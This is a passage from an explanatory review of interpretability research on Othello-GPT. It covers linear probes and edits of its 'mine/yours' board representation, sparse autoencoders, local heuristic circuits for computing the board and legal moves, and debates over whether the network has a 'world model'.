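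The coding c = m × t can also be tested. If the network uses the player to move to work out mine and yours, then changing the player to move early enough should swap mine and yours across the whole board. Baldwin added the "Black to play" direction after layer 1 in a position where White was to move. Over the next few layers, mine and yours swapped in the board that the probe decoded, though not on every square. The final predictions were the right moves for Black, plus two illegal ones with equally high probability. The edit still had a recognisable effect after layer 3. So the network uses the player to move in building its board, and doesn't just store it in a readable form.

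### When a readable direction is a poor handle

Even when a linear probe can read the board from a network, editing the board representation may not change the network's moves. The clearest example is the single-layer networks that Hazineh and colleagues trained. A linear probe could read most of the board from them, but edits left their moves unchanged. The same team found that the board is about equally readable after the first layer in networks with one, four or eight layers. The single-layer network therefore records the board nearly as well up to that point, but it lacks later layers that could use the record. A network with four layers and one attention head per layer responded to edits much as the full network with eight layers and eight heads per layer did, so using the board this way does not take a large model.

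Even in the full-sized network, the directions for different squares overlap somewhat. In one of Baldwin's examples, flipping the disc in the corner at A1 should not have changed the legal moves. The edit also flipped B2 in the decoded board, and the network then gave too little probability to B4, which was legal. Its predictions matched the decoded board rather than the one Baldwin intended. Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap was in the network or whether the probe had learned to use B2 as a clue to A1 because the two squares are often correlated in real games.

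An experiment by Baldwin shows that a high probe score can be misleading. Baldwin generated games in which each game's players favoured one corner of the board, choosing the legal move nearest to it 80% of the time, and trained another network on them. A linear probe could identify the favoured corner with up to 99% accuracy. But the same kind of probe reached 93% on the network trained on unbiased games, which had no reason to represent a preference. The probe could infer the corner from where discs had piled up. In the network trained on biased games, adding the direction for a different corner changed the top predicted move in some cases but never fully removed the old preference. It also disturbed the decoded board, and at high strength it made the network predict legal and illegal moves alike. Editing worked with the board directions, which is a good reason to give those edits more weight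 than the 99.6% probe accuracy.

### A risky prediction

Nanda had expected a linear representation. The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks generally store the features they compute as directions in activation space. If so, one can change a feature by adding or subtracting its direction, and read it by measuring how far the activations extend along that direction, which is all a linear probe does. The usual argument for the hypothesis is that a network consists largely of matrix multiplications. Every neuron first takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, so every neuron in the next layer can directly use a feature that lies along a direction, in any combination with other features.

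The 2022 result looked like a counterexample, but Nanda was unsure whether it was one. He suspected that the probe computed colours from simpler linear features, but he took the successful edits as moderate evidence that the representation was nonlinear. He later learned that two other researchers had disagreed about this before his result. According to Nanda, Chris Olah, a leading figure in interpretability research, had predicted that the probe was computing something from an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, believed the network's representation was nonlinear.

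The hypothesis led to a correct prediction that informed people had doubted. It deserves less credit if its defenders could easily have explained away a failure. They can always respond to a failed linear probe by proposing different labels, and with enough attempts some set might fit. But Nanda took his labels from the behaviour of neurons rather than trying sets until one fit, and the resulting directions then passed the steering test, though nobody had trained them for it. That makes the result considerably stronger than a lucky relabelling.

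This result comes from one network and one game, so it doesn't prove that all features are single directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, cite several studies of language models in which a concept has a more complex shape, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

Nanda and colleagues took their success as a warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. Black and white are the obvious categories for a spectator, but they are awkward for Othello-GPT, which has to predict both players' moves. A move is legal if it encloses the opponent's discs between two of one's own, whichever colour those are, so a network that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of the rule. This seems natural in hindsight, but a team of experienced researchers had missed it, and their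 black and white labels led them to conclude wrongly that the representation was nonlinear.

The paper also discusses whether linearity is a property of the network alone. Suppose a network that calculates gravitational forces contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law. The choice depends on which quantity one considers basic. For Othello, there is a better case for treating mine/yours as basic than black/white, because the later layers respond when an experimenter changes the mine/yours coding. But a failed probe on some other network may only mean that nobody has thought of the right quantity to probe for yet.

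### Does the board turn up without being sought?

All these probes test for features the researcher has specified in advance. That is easy with Othello, but for most networks nobody has a complete list of features to test for. A method that found the board without labels would be more useful, and would also address the complaint that the probes only return what people put into them.

The best-known candidate is the sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a short list of ingredients. It first turns the activations x into a long list of numbers, none of them negative:

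f = ReLU(Wx + b)

It then rebuilds x by giving each number its own direction and adding up the results:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + a constant

Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, weighted by λ, penalises using many ingredients at once, so most of the numbers are zero for any given input. Researchers then look for directions that correspond to something recognisable.

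Othello-GPT is a good test of sparse autoencoders because the right answer is known. In 2024 Robert Huben checked one autoencoder's features against 180 facts about the board (mine, yours or empty for each of the 60 playable squares) and found matches for 9 of them.

The probes and edits show that the network does represent the board, so this poor result most likely reflects a fault in the method, possibly because a board is not sparse. An average position has about 34 discs, and a full description needs at least that many features active at once, which the penalty discourages. The autoencoder may do better by its own standard with features that stand for common combinations of discs. Karvonen and colleagues, also in 2024, used Othello and chess boards to measure improvements in sparse autoencoders. Theirs recovered much more of the board, but still less than linear probes trained for the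 purpose. So when the method fails to find something in a network whose contents are unknown, that is not strong evidence that it is absent.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried a different way to do without board labels. They trained seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello games and tested whether the models learned similar representations. For each pair, they looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to the other's. They did this both with and without information about which activations came from the same position. The aligned activations had cosine similarities of 69% to 97%, where 100% means that they point in the same direction. Yuan and Søgaard considered this stronger evidence for a world model than either of the earlier Othello papers had offered.

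That seems too generous. The alignment compares models only with one another, not with a board, and two models could be similar because both keep a record of the moves. The models in this comparison had also been trained on only 20,000 games each, and between 24% and 38% of their top predictions on similar random games were illegal. BART and Mistral reached the highest similarity, 97.2%, when about a third of each model's predictions were illegal. Since models that break the rules this often can still be so similar, their similarity is weak evidence that they have a good model of the board. All seven models made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time when trained on the full set of random games, but the similarity scores do not come from those versions.

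Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' vectors for different squares. In examples from T5 and Mistral, the square whose vector was most similar to that of the predicted move was next to it on the board. The input contains nothing about which squares are neighbours, so this is closer to finding a board without looking for one. But every move in Othello has to be next to an opposing disc, so neighbouring squares tend to become playable in similar circumstances, and the statistics of which moves occur together might produce the same pattern on their own.

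Lee and colleagues examined the layout of the board with better controls. An ordinary linear probe learns 192 separate directions, three for each of 64 squares, and nothing in it connects "D5 is mine" with "D5 is yours" or with "D6 is mine". Their tensor product probe has to build all 192 from shared parts. It learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content, and it turns the activations into a matrix B that records which content goes with which square. The score for content c on square s is

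score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

The probe used 52 numbers per square and two per content. It was right 99% of the time, matching the linear probe's accuracy with a little over half as many parameters. When the linear probe was compressed to the same size with a general-purpose method, it was right only 85% of the time. So the 192 directions share the structure that the probe assumes. Edits based on this structure steered the network's moves with almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once.

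The training labels for this probe number the squares but do not specify how they are arranged, yet the vectors it learned reflect the arrangement. About 60% of the vectors closest to a given square's vector belonged to neighbouring squares on the board, and most of the others belonged to squares in the same row, column or diagonal. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounted for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were.

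To find out how much of this came from the game's statistics, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on real Othello positions encoded with random vectors, without any network. Distance then accounted for 24% of the variation, and for only 3% when the boards had randomly coloured discs. The sceptic's explanation therefore covers a good part of the pattern, but less than half. The rest comes from how Othello-GPT arranges its activations, and is the best evidence so far that the network's record of the game is laid out somewhat like a board and is more than a list of 64 separate facts.

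Lee and colleagues describe a pattern in the network's finished representation of the board. They did not study how this pattern relates to the steps that produce the representation, and they do not claim that the network builds it by combining separate square and colour vectors. Nanda and colleagues had begun studying those steps in 2023, using their linear directions to trace how the network registers empty and flipped squares. They had also noticed that late in a game, the network often computes the legal moves before its representation of the board is correct.

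## How does the network work out the board and the legal moves?

Othello-GPT has to turn the list of moves into a representation of the board, and then turn that representation into a list of legal moves. The editing experiments show that the two steps are connected, but they don't show how the network carries out either one.

In 2024 a research team tried to reverse-engineer how the network works out the board and the legal moves. Its best guess was that the network relies on "a bag of independent heuristics", many small rules that each cover a few squares and are often but not always right. The team could not rule out a single compact algorithm working alongside these rules.

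### Too few layers to replay the game

Othello-GPT can't work out the board the way a person would, by replaying the game and flipping discs after each move. Flipping the right discs at move 20 requires knowing the board after move 19, which requires knowing the board after move 18, and so on. But each layer processes all the moves in parallel, and its attention heads can only use what earlier layers have computed. If each layer added one move to the board, the network's eight layers would cover only eight moves of a game that can last 60.

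*othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post by Alfred Wong, makes the same argument about a smaller network trained on 6×6 Othello. Replaying those games would take 31 layers, yet probes can read nearly the whole board after about five, so the network must work on many moves at once. The version of the board it takes from earlier positions is unfinished and may contain mistakes, which its method has to cope with.

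### Which squares hold a disc

The easiest part is telling occupied squares from empty ones. Nanda and colleagues found that the attention heads in the first layer do most of this by copying each move to later positions. When a head copies move m, it adds a multiple of the vector

e × V × O

where e is the vector that represents move m at the input, and V and O are the head's fixed weight matrices. The researchers compared this vector with the direction their probe had learned for "this square is empty". The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 across the 60 playable squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. Copying a move is therefore close to subtracting "empty" for its square. A probe could separate empty from occupied squares 76.8% of the time before the first attention step and 98.9% of the time after it.

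*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note from the 2024 project, traces this in more detail. In the first layer's MLP, each playable square has its own neuron, which is active only when someone has just played there. One attention head brings in the move from one turn ago, and another the move from two turns ago. Other heads seem to cover each player's earlier moves, but the note fully traces only the first two.

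Some of this computation is redundant. The input vector identifies the latest move, so the 60 neurons repeat information the network already has. In the 6×6 network, Wong found a head in the third layer that mainly records whether D5 is occupied, although that information was available after the first attention step. Wong had no explanation for this.

### Whose discs they are

Working out who owns each disc is harder because discs flip. Many attention heads draw only on moves by the player about to move, or only on moves by the opponent. Hazineh and colleagues found that these two types make up 62.5% of the heads in the first layer and over 99% in the third and fourth.

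This division suits a network that labels discs "mine" and "yours", because the labels swap every turn. If nobody flips a disc, its label from two moves ago is still correct, but its label from one move ago has to be reversed. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024) traces both operations in a smaller, six-layer network. In its example, one head copied a disc's label unchanged from move 6 to move 8. Another changed the labels of three discs from "mine" at move 7 to "yours" at move 8.

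Jim Maar's *Exploring How OthelloGPT Computes Its World Model* (2025), a LessWrong post based on a bachelor's thesis, combined these observations into what he called the previous colour circuit. On this account, the heads take a weighted average of a disc's colour at earlier positions, with more weight on recent positions and on those at which the disc flipped. In one game, the early layers represented the disc on D3 as white at move 18, although a player had flipped it to black at move 16. At move 19, the strong signal from the flip outweighed the mistake.

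To test this, Maar reduced the heads' input to a few directions, for "mine", "yours", "flipped" and the average activation, and checked whether the heads still produced the same colours. Over 64,000 games, the colours matched on 81.8% of occupied squares, and agreement reached 97% for some combinations of layer, move and square. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the circuit captures much of what the heads do, but Maar describes it as a rough approximation.

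The circuit depends on a record of which discs have flipped, and Nanda and colleagues had already found one. They trained a linear probe to identify the discs flipped by the latest move. Since most squares don't flip on any given move, they measured success by the F1 score instead of accuracy:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and R is the share of real flips the probe detects. The score rose from 75% near the input to 97% in the later layers.

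They also tested whether the network uses this record. They subtracted the "flipped" direction for one disc and compared the predictions with the legal moves on a board where that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.69 to 0.49, so the record does affect the predictions, though this edit works less well than changing the disc's owner directly.

Nanda and colleagues had not expected the network to record the latest flips. These flips are the difference between one board and the next, so a record of them would be most useful to a system that replays the game. Maar's circuit suggests the network could also use the record to mark which earlier positions should count most when the heads copy a disc's colour.

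He and colleagues also traced how their smaller network detected one flip. Three features in the first layer picked up three consecutive moves on the same line, coloured white, black and white. The MLP in the second layer combined these features like an AND gate, marking the middle disc as flipped only when all three were present. The researchers stressed that they had traced this for a specific input and were not giving a general account of how the network detects flips.

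### The A4 rule

The best-documented rule comes from another of the 2024 team's working notes, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*. Its author looked for an early change in how the network represented a square. In one game, the network was undecided about C4 after the first layer but had it correctly as "theirs" after the second. Much of the change came from a neuron called L1N421. (Researchers usually number the eight layers from 0 to 7, so this is neuron 421 in the second layer.) The neuron appears to follow this rule:

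*If a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, push B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs".*

A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares lie in a straight line inward from it. "Theirs" refers to the player who has just played A4, the opponent of the player about to move. That player must have flipped at least one disc, and a disc placed at A4 often flips discs on this line. The rule doesn't need to check whether D4 holds a disc, because it is one of the four centre squares that are filled from the start.

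The rule checks whether B4 and C4 hold discs, but not whose they are. This is a problem when A4 flips discs only along the edge or a diagonal, since B4 or C4 may then still belong to the player about to move. The note's author checked 50 games:

| B4 and C4 after a disc on A4 | Games | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Active, and right about both |
| At least one empty | 6 | Inactive |
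| Both occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Active, and wrong about at least one |

The neuron was right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games in which it was active. In the other seven, later layers corrected the mistake. In the note, a label counts as settled once the probe gives it a probability above 80%. By that standard, the correct label was settled in the second layer in one game, in the fourth in four, and in the fifth in two.

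The network checks B4 in several steps. When someone plays A4, the first-layer neuron for that square pushes L1N421 to become active, but another first-layer neuron, L0N377, pushes more strongly against it. If someone played B4 earlier, three attention heads carry a signal from that move that keeps L0N377 inactive, so L1N421 can become active. If B4 is still empty, no such signal arrives and L0N377 keeps L1N421 inactive. The network presumably checks C4 in a similar way, but the author did not trace how.

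The rule accounts for only 20–25% of the change in C4's label, even in the example that led to its discovery. Neuron L1N421 contributed about 37% of the change, and about 60% of its activity came from the signal that someone had played A4. Two other neurons, which also push several squares on this line toward "theirs", supplied about another 30% of the MLP's contribution. So several overlapping rules can affect the same square at one move.

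The neuron does not apply the same rule elsewhere on the board. A general procedure for flipping discs would work on every square, including A4, so a neuron devoted to this one line looks more like part of a large collection of local rules. But one rule is not enough to show that the network computes the whole board this way, which remains a conjecture in the note.

The team had some indirect evidence for this. In many games, the probability that the probe gave to a square's label rose and fell repeatedly over the first five layers, as one would expect if the network were adding up unreliable rules and correcting their mistakes as it went. However, the team read every layer with a single probe trained on a late layer, so some of the fluctuation may come from the probe.

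### From the board to legal moves

There is more evidence for local rules in the second step. A move is legal if, in at least one direction, the empty square is followed by a straight line of one or more opposing discs and then one of the player's own. Wong gives the example of a neuron in the 6×6 network that is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine". Its output raises the score for playing F2.

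An 8×8 board has 336 horizontal patterns of this kind, 336 vertical and 364 diagonal, or 1,036 altogether. The 2024 team treated each MLP neuron as a detector and checked, across 60,000 positions, whether the neuron was active when any pattern in a group was present. The team counted only groups whose patterns all make the same move legal.

The team found 610 neurons with an F1 score above 0.99 and called them board-pattern neurons. Those in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers alone covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the required score to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

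The true coverage may be higher, because 76 of the 1,036 patterns cannot occur. They require one of the four centre squares to be empty, and those squares are always occupied. If the team's percentages count these patterns as missed, the neurons cover about 81% of the remaining patterns by the stricter standard and about 98% by the looser one.

A neuron can detect a pattern without affecting the prediction, so the team also removed the pattern neurons' contributions in positions containing their patterns. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average and hardly changed the probabilities of other moves. A drop is expected if these neurons promote legal moves. It may be small because several neurons detect the same pattern, so the others make up for a missing one.

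Removing a pattern neuron in the last layer raised the probability of its move by 15% on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The team attributed this to training on random games, which rewards giving every legal move the same probability. Several patterns can make the same move legal at once, so earlier layers may promote it too strongly, and the last layer could then even out the scores.

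Some other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, regardless of which moves were played. The team called them clock neurons and suggested that they adjust the probability of moves by stage of the game. For example, corners are never playable in the first few moves but often are near the end. This would be a useful statistical shortcut that requires no information about the current board. The team did not establish how the network uses these neurons.

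The two steps also overlap. Nanda and colleagues applied the network's final map, which turns activations into move scores, after every layer, not just the last. The top-ranked move was illegal in 21.5% of cases after the first layer, 4.9% after the fifth and 0.1% after the eighth, compared with 85.6% for an untrained network. The network therefore makes fairly good predictions well before its representation of the board is complete. The 2024 team found that illegal moves next to an occupied square tended to score higher than other illegal moves. This fits a simple rule that a move must be next to a disc, which is necessary but not sufficient for the move to be legal.

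### How much the rules explain

Maar tested whether individual neurons follow rules for flipping discs. One second-layer neuron, for example, appeared to detect discs enclosed on the diagonal between C2 and a new disc on F5, G6 or H7. Maar then defined a large set of such rules, each specifying the disc at the far end of the line, the direction, and the number of discs to flip. He matched neurons to rules by comparing each neuron's average activity when a rule applied and when it didn't.

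For each move, he kept only the neurons matched to rules that applied and set all the others in the layer to their average activity. If the matched neurons were computing the flips, the network should still have registered the right ones. It did no better than when he set every neuron to its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched some rule that few were set to their average.

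Maar considered this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. He noted that he had tested only one set of rules and that his code might have had a bug. His rules were also exact conditions for a flip, whereas the A4 rule is a rough guess that ignores the colours of B4 and C4. A network built from many rough guesses could fail his test. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that particular neurons are responsible for particular flips than against the idea that the network uses a bag of heuristics.

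Singh, Wen and colleagues ran a broader test in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, published in November 2025. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the content of each square, the latest move and which discs it had flipped. Each prediction used at most four questions in a row, such as whether D1 is "theirs" and then whether E2 is "mine".

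A tree's fit is measured by R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activity that the tree predicts. In the sixth layer, 913 of 2,048 neurons, or 45%, had an R² above 0.7. Rule-like neurons were most common in the sixth and seventh layers, where the network does much of the computation for finding legal moves. Trees given the board decoded from the network did about as well as trees given the true board.

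The researchers then replaced the well-fitted neurons with the outputs of their trees, across whole layers at a time, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed the same neurons or set them to their average activity, performance fell sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. So the trees capture most of what these neurons contribute to predicting legal moves. The attention heads and the neurons that the trees fitted poorly stayed in place, so the experiment does not show that rules could replace the whole network.

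The researchers ran a more specific test to see whether removing the neurons for one pattern affects only that pattern. For each square, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal, and used the trees to find the neurons that respond to one of them. They removed those neurons in positions containing only that pattern, and then in positions containing only the other. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 area.

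| Effect on the move's probability | Pattern whose neurons they removed | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop, in percentage points | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The effect was weaker for the 12 playable squares closest to the centre, which the researchers thought might share more of their neurons.

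Removing the neurons for one pattern did much more damage to that pattern than to the other, which supports the claim that the neurons do what their trees describe. But when only one of the two patterns was present and its neurons were removed, the move still kept more than a tenth of its original probability in almost two thirds of cases. Singh and colleagues concluded that they had missed other mechanisms the network uses to predict these moves. Trees limited to four questions cannot capture long patterns well, and studying neurons one at a time misses anything that groups of neurons or attention heads compute together. The researchers gave Maar's account of how ownership changes spread between moves as an example of a mechanism outside their analysis.

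Another of Maar's findings suggests that attention also matters late in the computation. Before the last MLP, he replaced the residual stream with only the first layer's output plus the output of the last layer's attention heads. The share of illegal top predictions rose only from 0.007% to 0.061%. So the last layer's attention can carry most of what the layers in between have computed. A list of what each neuron adds directly to the move scores would not show this route.

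### Legal moves before the board

If the network always worked out the board first, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct list of moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding the first layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right, and the first at which the highest-ranked moves were exactly the legal ones. The board usually came first early in the game, but from about move 30 the legal moves sometimes did, increasingly often as the game went on.

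The test may have been too strict, since a network can find the legal moves without getting every square right. The researchers therefore tried requiring only 90% of the squares, and then only the squares needed to make each legal move playable. Late in the game, the legal moves still often appeared at an earlier layer than the required squares. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game, and in some positions they did not recover the whole board correctly from any layer.

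Simpler rules may be enough late in the game. Few squares are empty, and a growing share of them are legal moves, so the network could do well by checking whether an empty square is surrounded by discs of a particular kind. Wong points out that for the final move, it only has to find the one square that nobody has played.

The network still uses the board after move 30. Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions from this part of the game and found an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without the edits, which is nearly as good as their result for games in general. They suggested that the network might have several circuits for finding legal moves, or that simple rules in the early layers might give a rough answer that later layers refine using the board. Both could be true, and the steady fall in errors from layer to layer fits the second.

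The edits are also evidence against Hazineh and colleagues' suggestion that the network may rely only on surface statistics late in the game. Their own late-game edits may have had less effect because they changed one layer at a time, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited every layer.

The network's remaining mistakes might help show where its rules fail. When Cao et al. had it generate 1,000 complete games, choosing each move at random according to its predicted probabilities, 115 contained an illegal move. Two teams proposed explanations for such errors but did not test them. The 2024 team suggested that errors may occur in rare positions that the heuristics handle badly. He et al. proposed, more specifically, that attention also copies outdated labels from earlier moves, and that the newer information sometimes fails to outweigh them.

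## If the board is computed by many local rules, is it still a world model?

The probing and editing experiments showed that Othello-GPT represents the current board. The 2024 heuristics report was about how the network computes that board. These are separate questions, so even if hundreds of overlapping rules produce the board, it can still be accurate and later layers can still use it.

The heuristics report doesn't refute the earlier findings. It counts against the world-model reading only if a board computed by many local rules can't be a world model. Researchers disagree about whether it can, partly because they mean different things by "world model".

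### A definition that leaves the method open

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition under which the method doesn't matter. They cut the network into two parts. The first part, f₁, turns the input into activations, and the second, f₂, turns the activations into predictions. Let α be the process that turns a game into a list of moves, and g a simple readout, such as a linear probe. Let φ be a simple function that picks out the aspect of the world one cares about, here the content of each square. The activations contain a world model if

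φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The equation holds when looking at the board gives the same answer as running the game's moves through the first part of the network and applying the probe.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. The network must have learned the model, the model must affect the output, and the model must be "emergent", meaning that no equally simple function could recover it from the output. Othello should meet this last condition, because when only one legal move is left, a perfect prediction identifies one square and reveals very little about the other 63.

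These conditions don't restrict how f₁ works, so it can be a bag of heuristics. In an appendix, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite evidence that Othello-GPT uses brittle heuristics despite having a world model. They conclude that if a network satisfies the equation only approximately, its world model explains only part of its behaviour.

The definition may be too generous. They give the example of a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards by looking up the moves in a table, which they think it unhelpful to describe as having a model of the game. But an Othello program that looked up the board in an enormous table, then worked out the legal moves from that board, would seem to satisfy every condition. Excluding it would require a further condition on how a system arrives at the board, and compactness is the obvious candidate.

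### Other meanings of the term

Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that "world model" has become a buzzword without an agreed definition. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) makes the same point and bases its own definition on latent variables, the hidden quantities that generate the data.

In reinforcement learning, where a system learns to act by trial and error, a world model usually has to predict what happens next. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a large network to form a compressed spatial and temporal representation of a simulated environment, then trained a small controller to act using that representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately left the prediction of consequences out of their definition of a world model.

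Othello-GPT meets this requirement only in a limited sense. When someone adds a move to the transcript, the network computes the new board from the history of moves, rather than by applying the new move to the board it has already computed. An experimenter's edit to the board therefore largely disappears at the next move. The experiments don't show that the network contains a function that takes any board and any move and returns the next board.

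In an older tradition, programmers write the world model themselves. Gary Marcus, in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, gives the example of a video game, which may store maps, the location of each character and the main character's inventory. A conventional Othello program would store the board explicitly and update it after each move. Othello-GPT was designed without such a structure, so its failure to meet this standard is not evidence about whether training can produce a substitute.

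A network meets a purely behavioural standard if it has recovered exactly which sequences of moves are legal. Othello-GPT fails a literal reading of this standard, because more than a tenth of the games it generated contained an illegal move. Vafa and colleagues developed measures of how far a network falls short.

| Meaning of "world model" | Does Othello-GPT have one? |
|---|---|
| A readable record of the current state that the network uses | Yes, to a good approximation |
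| A compact, general model that is easy to use | Easy to use, but compactness and generality are undecided |
| A simulator that predicts the result of an action from any state | Undecided; shown only for boards that follow from a transcript |
| A data structure that programmers built in | No, by design |
| Exact knowledge of which sequences are legal | No, though it comes close on most moves |

### Epicycles and orreries

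Mitchell asks for more than a record of the current state. In her February 2025 essay, she describes a world model as something that captures causal and abstract features of the world, where "abstract" can also mean compressed. It is also relevant to the system's tasks and "algorithmically efficient", meaning that it doesn't take too much work to use. Her example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system that makes it easy to see where the planets will be. She contrasts this with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions using epicycles, circles whose centres move along other circles.

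She accepts that Othello-GPT's board representation is causal and relevant to its task. She and several collaborators tried to disprove Nanda and colleagues' claims and failed. But she argues that if the heuristics conjecture is right, the network is closer to Ptolemy's astronomy than to an orrery. Its rules would be specific to particular squares, some would contradict others, and the collection would be hard to adapt to a 10×10 board.

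Mitchell also suggests why people might rely less than networks on many local rules. Human working memory, processing speed and energy are limited, and our environment keeps changing, so we may have to form compact models that we can reuse. A network with millions of parameters and a single unchanging game can learn a separate rule for each part of the board.

In September 2025, Quanta Magazine illustrated a similar view with the parable of the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. The article suggests that researchers looking for a coherent Othello board find only pieces. This fits the findings about how the model computes the board, which it does with many local rules, but not the findings about how it represents the board. Linear probes recover nearly the whole board from a single layer.

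Mitchell's point about efficiency also applies mainly to how the network produces the board. Using the board afterwards takes little computation. A single weighted sum is enough to read a square, and when Baldwin overwrote the latest activations with nothing but a board, the later layers still produced mostly sensible moves.

Her point about abstraction is harder to answer, but the 10×10 board is a poor test of it. Othello-GPT has no tokens for the 36 extra squares, so it would fail whatever algorithm it used. An orrery has a similar limitation, because adding a planet requires new gears. A better test would change the rules on the same board and measure how much retraining the network needs compared with one trained from scratch.

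### Would an exact algorithm look different?

Several readers responded to the 2024 report by questioning whether local rules are evidence against an algorithm at all. One compared the network to a circuit that adds binary numbers in parallel. People who add by hand work from right to left, carrying a digit when necessary. The circuit doesn't wait for earlier carries. For each place i, it checks whether there is some lower place j such that

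- both numbers have a 1 at place j, and
- at least one of them has a 1 at every place between j and i.

Each component checks one stretch of digits to determine whether a carry reaches place i. Anyone who examined the components one by one might see only unrelated local checks, even though together they add perfectly.

The rule for legal moves in Othello has much the same form, with a condition on each end of a line and another on every square in between. We would expect a parallel version of the exact rule to have neurons that each detect a few such lines, so finding them is not evidence against the model using an algorithm.

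This reply works less well for the rules that build the board, because parallel computation explains why they are local but not why they are unreliable. Every component of the adder gives the correct result for the digits it handles, but the A4 neuron sometimes gives the wrong result for the squares it covers.

One could still argue that an early step doesn't have to be right, because an exact method might start with a guess and then correct it. To show that Othello-GPT does this, researchers would have to trace the corrections and find that they follow from a general rule and occur whenever the guess is wrong. So far, they have seen later layers correct the A4 neuron's mistakes, but they don't know how those layers do it.

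### What eight layers can do

Another reply starts from the fact that Othello-GPT has too few layers to replay a game. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) adds that this restriction can force a transformer to repeat work, because an attention head may have to compute something that a later layer already computed at an earlier token.

A rule that applies to every square would not obviously save work either. A conventional program can run one check in a loop over all the squares, but an MLP has no such loop and needs a separate copy of the check for each square. The architecture doesn't allow a replay procedure for a full game, so training could not have produced one instead of heuristics.

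But this doesn't show that heuristics were the only option. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied how shallow transformers can track a state that changes step by step. They described such processes as

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

where q is the state, σ the latest input and δ the rule for updating the state. In Othello, q is the board together with the player to move, σ is a move, and δ places the disc, flips the enclosed ones and passes the turn. A "shortcut", in their sense, gets the right states with far fewer layers than there are steps.

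"Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata" proved that when the number of states is finite, a transformer can always compute the exact state in fewer layers than there are steps in the sequence. The method treats each move as a function that turns one board into another, and combines these functions before applying them to a board. The first round combines neighbouring moves into functions that cover two moves, the next produces functions that cover four, and so on. After six rounds, a single function covers up to 64 moves, enough for a whole game of Othello. Applying it to the starting position gives the current board. Othello-GPT's eight layers might therefore be enough for an exact method, judging by depth alone.

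Othello-GPT is too narrow to be using this general construction, in which the vector at each token grows in proportion to the number of states and the MLPs grow with the square of that number. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, while Othello-GPT has 512 numbers per token and 2,048 neurons per MLP.

The general construction needs these sizes, but a process with helpful structure may need much less. Liu and colleagues give the example of a character that walks left and right along a corridor and stays put when it hits a wall. A slightly modified transformer with only two layers can track its position, however long the corridor, by finding the last time it was at a wall. They also prove that for some other processes, no transformer of fixed depth and moderate width can keep track of arbitrarily long sequences, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Neither result settles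 the question for Othello, whose games last at most 60 moves.

The no-replay argument is correct but proves less than it may seem to. It rules out one kind of exact algorithm, and the general alternative is far too wide, but nobody knows whether some compact method exploits the special structure of Othello. Someone could answer this by designing such a method by hand and fitting it into eight layers. If it worked, the next question would be whether training ever produces it.

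### When a valid shortcut breaks

Liu and colleagues also trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 100-step sequences from 19 processes. For every process, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks were trained on at most a million sequences, far too few for memorisation to explain this accuracy.

The results were worse on unfamiliar sequences. In the simplest case, the input 1 flips a switch, the input 0 leaves it alone, and the network has to determine whether the switch is on. A transformer can do this in a single layer by counting the 1s and checking whether the total is odd. This method is exact in principle, but a network that has seen only sequences with about 50 ones may never have learned which of the rarer totals are odd. Its accuracy fell when the share of 1s changed and when the sequences were longer. An LSTM,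 an older type of network that updates its state one step at a time, made no errors in these tests, and neither did a transformer trained to write down each intermediate state.

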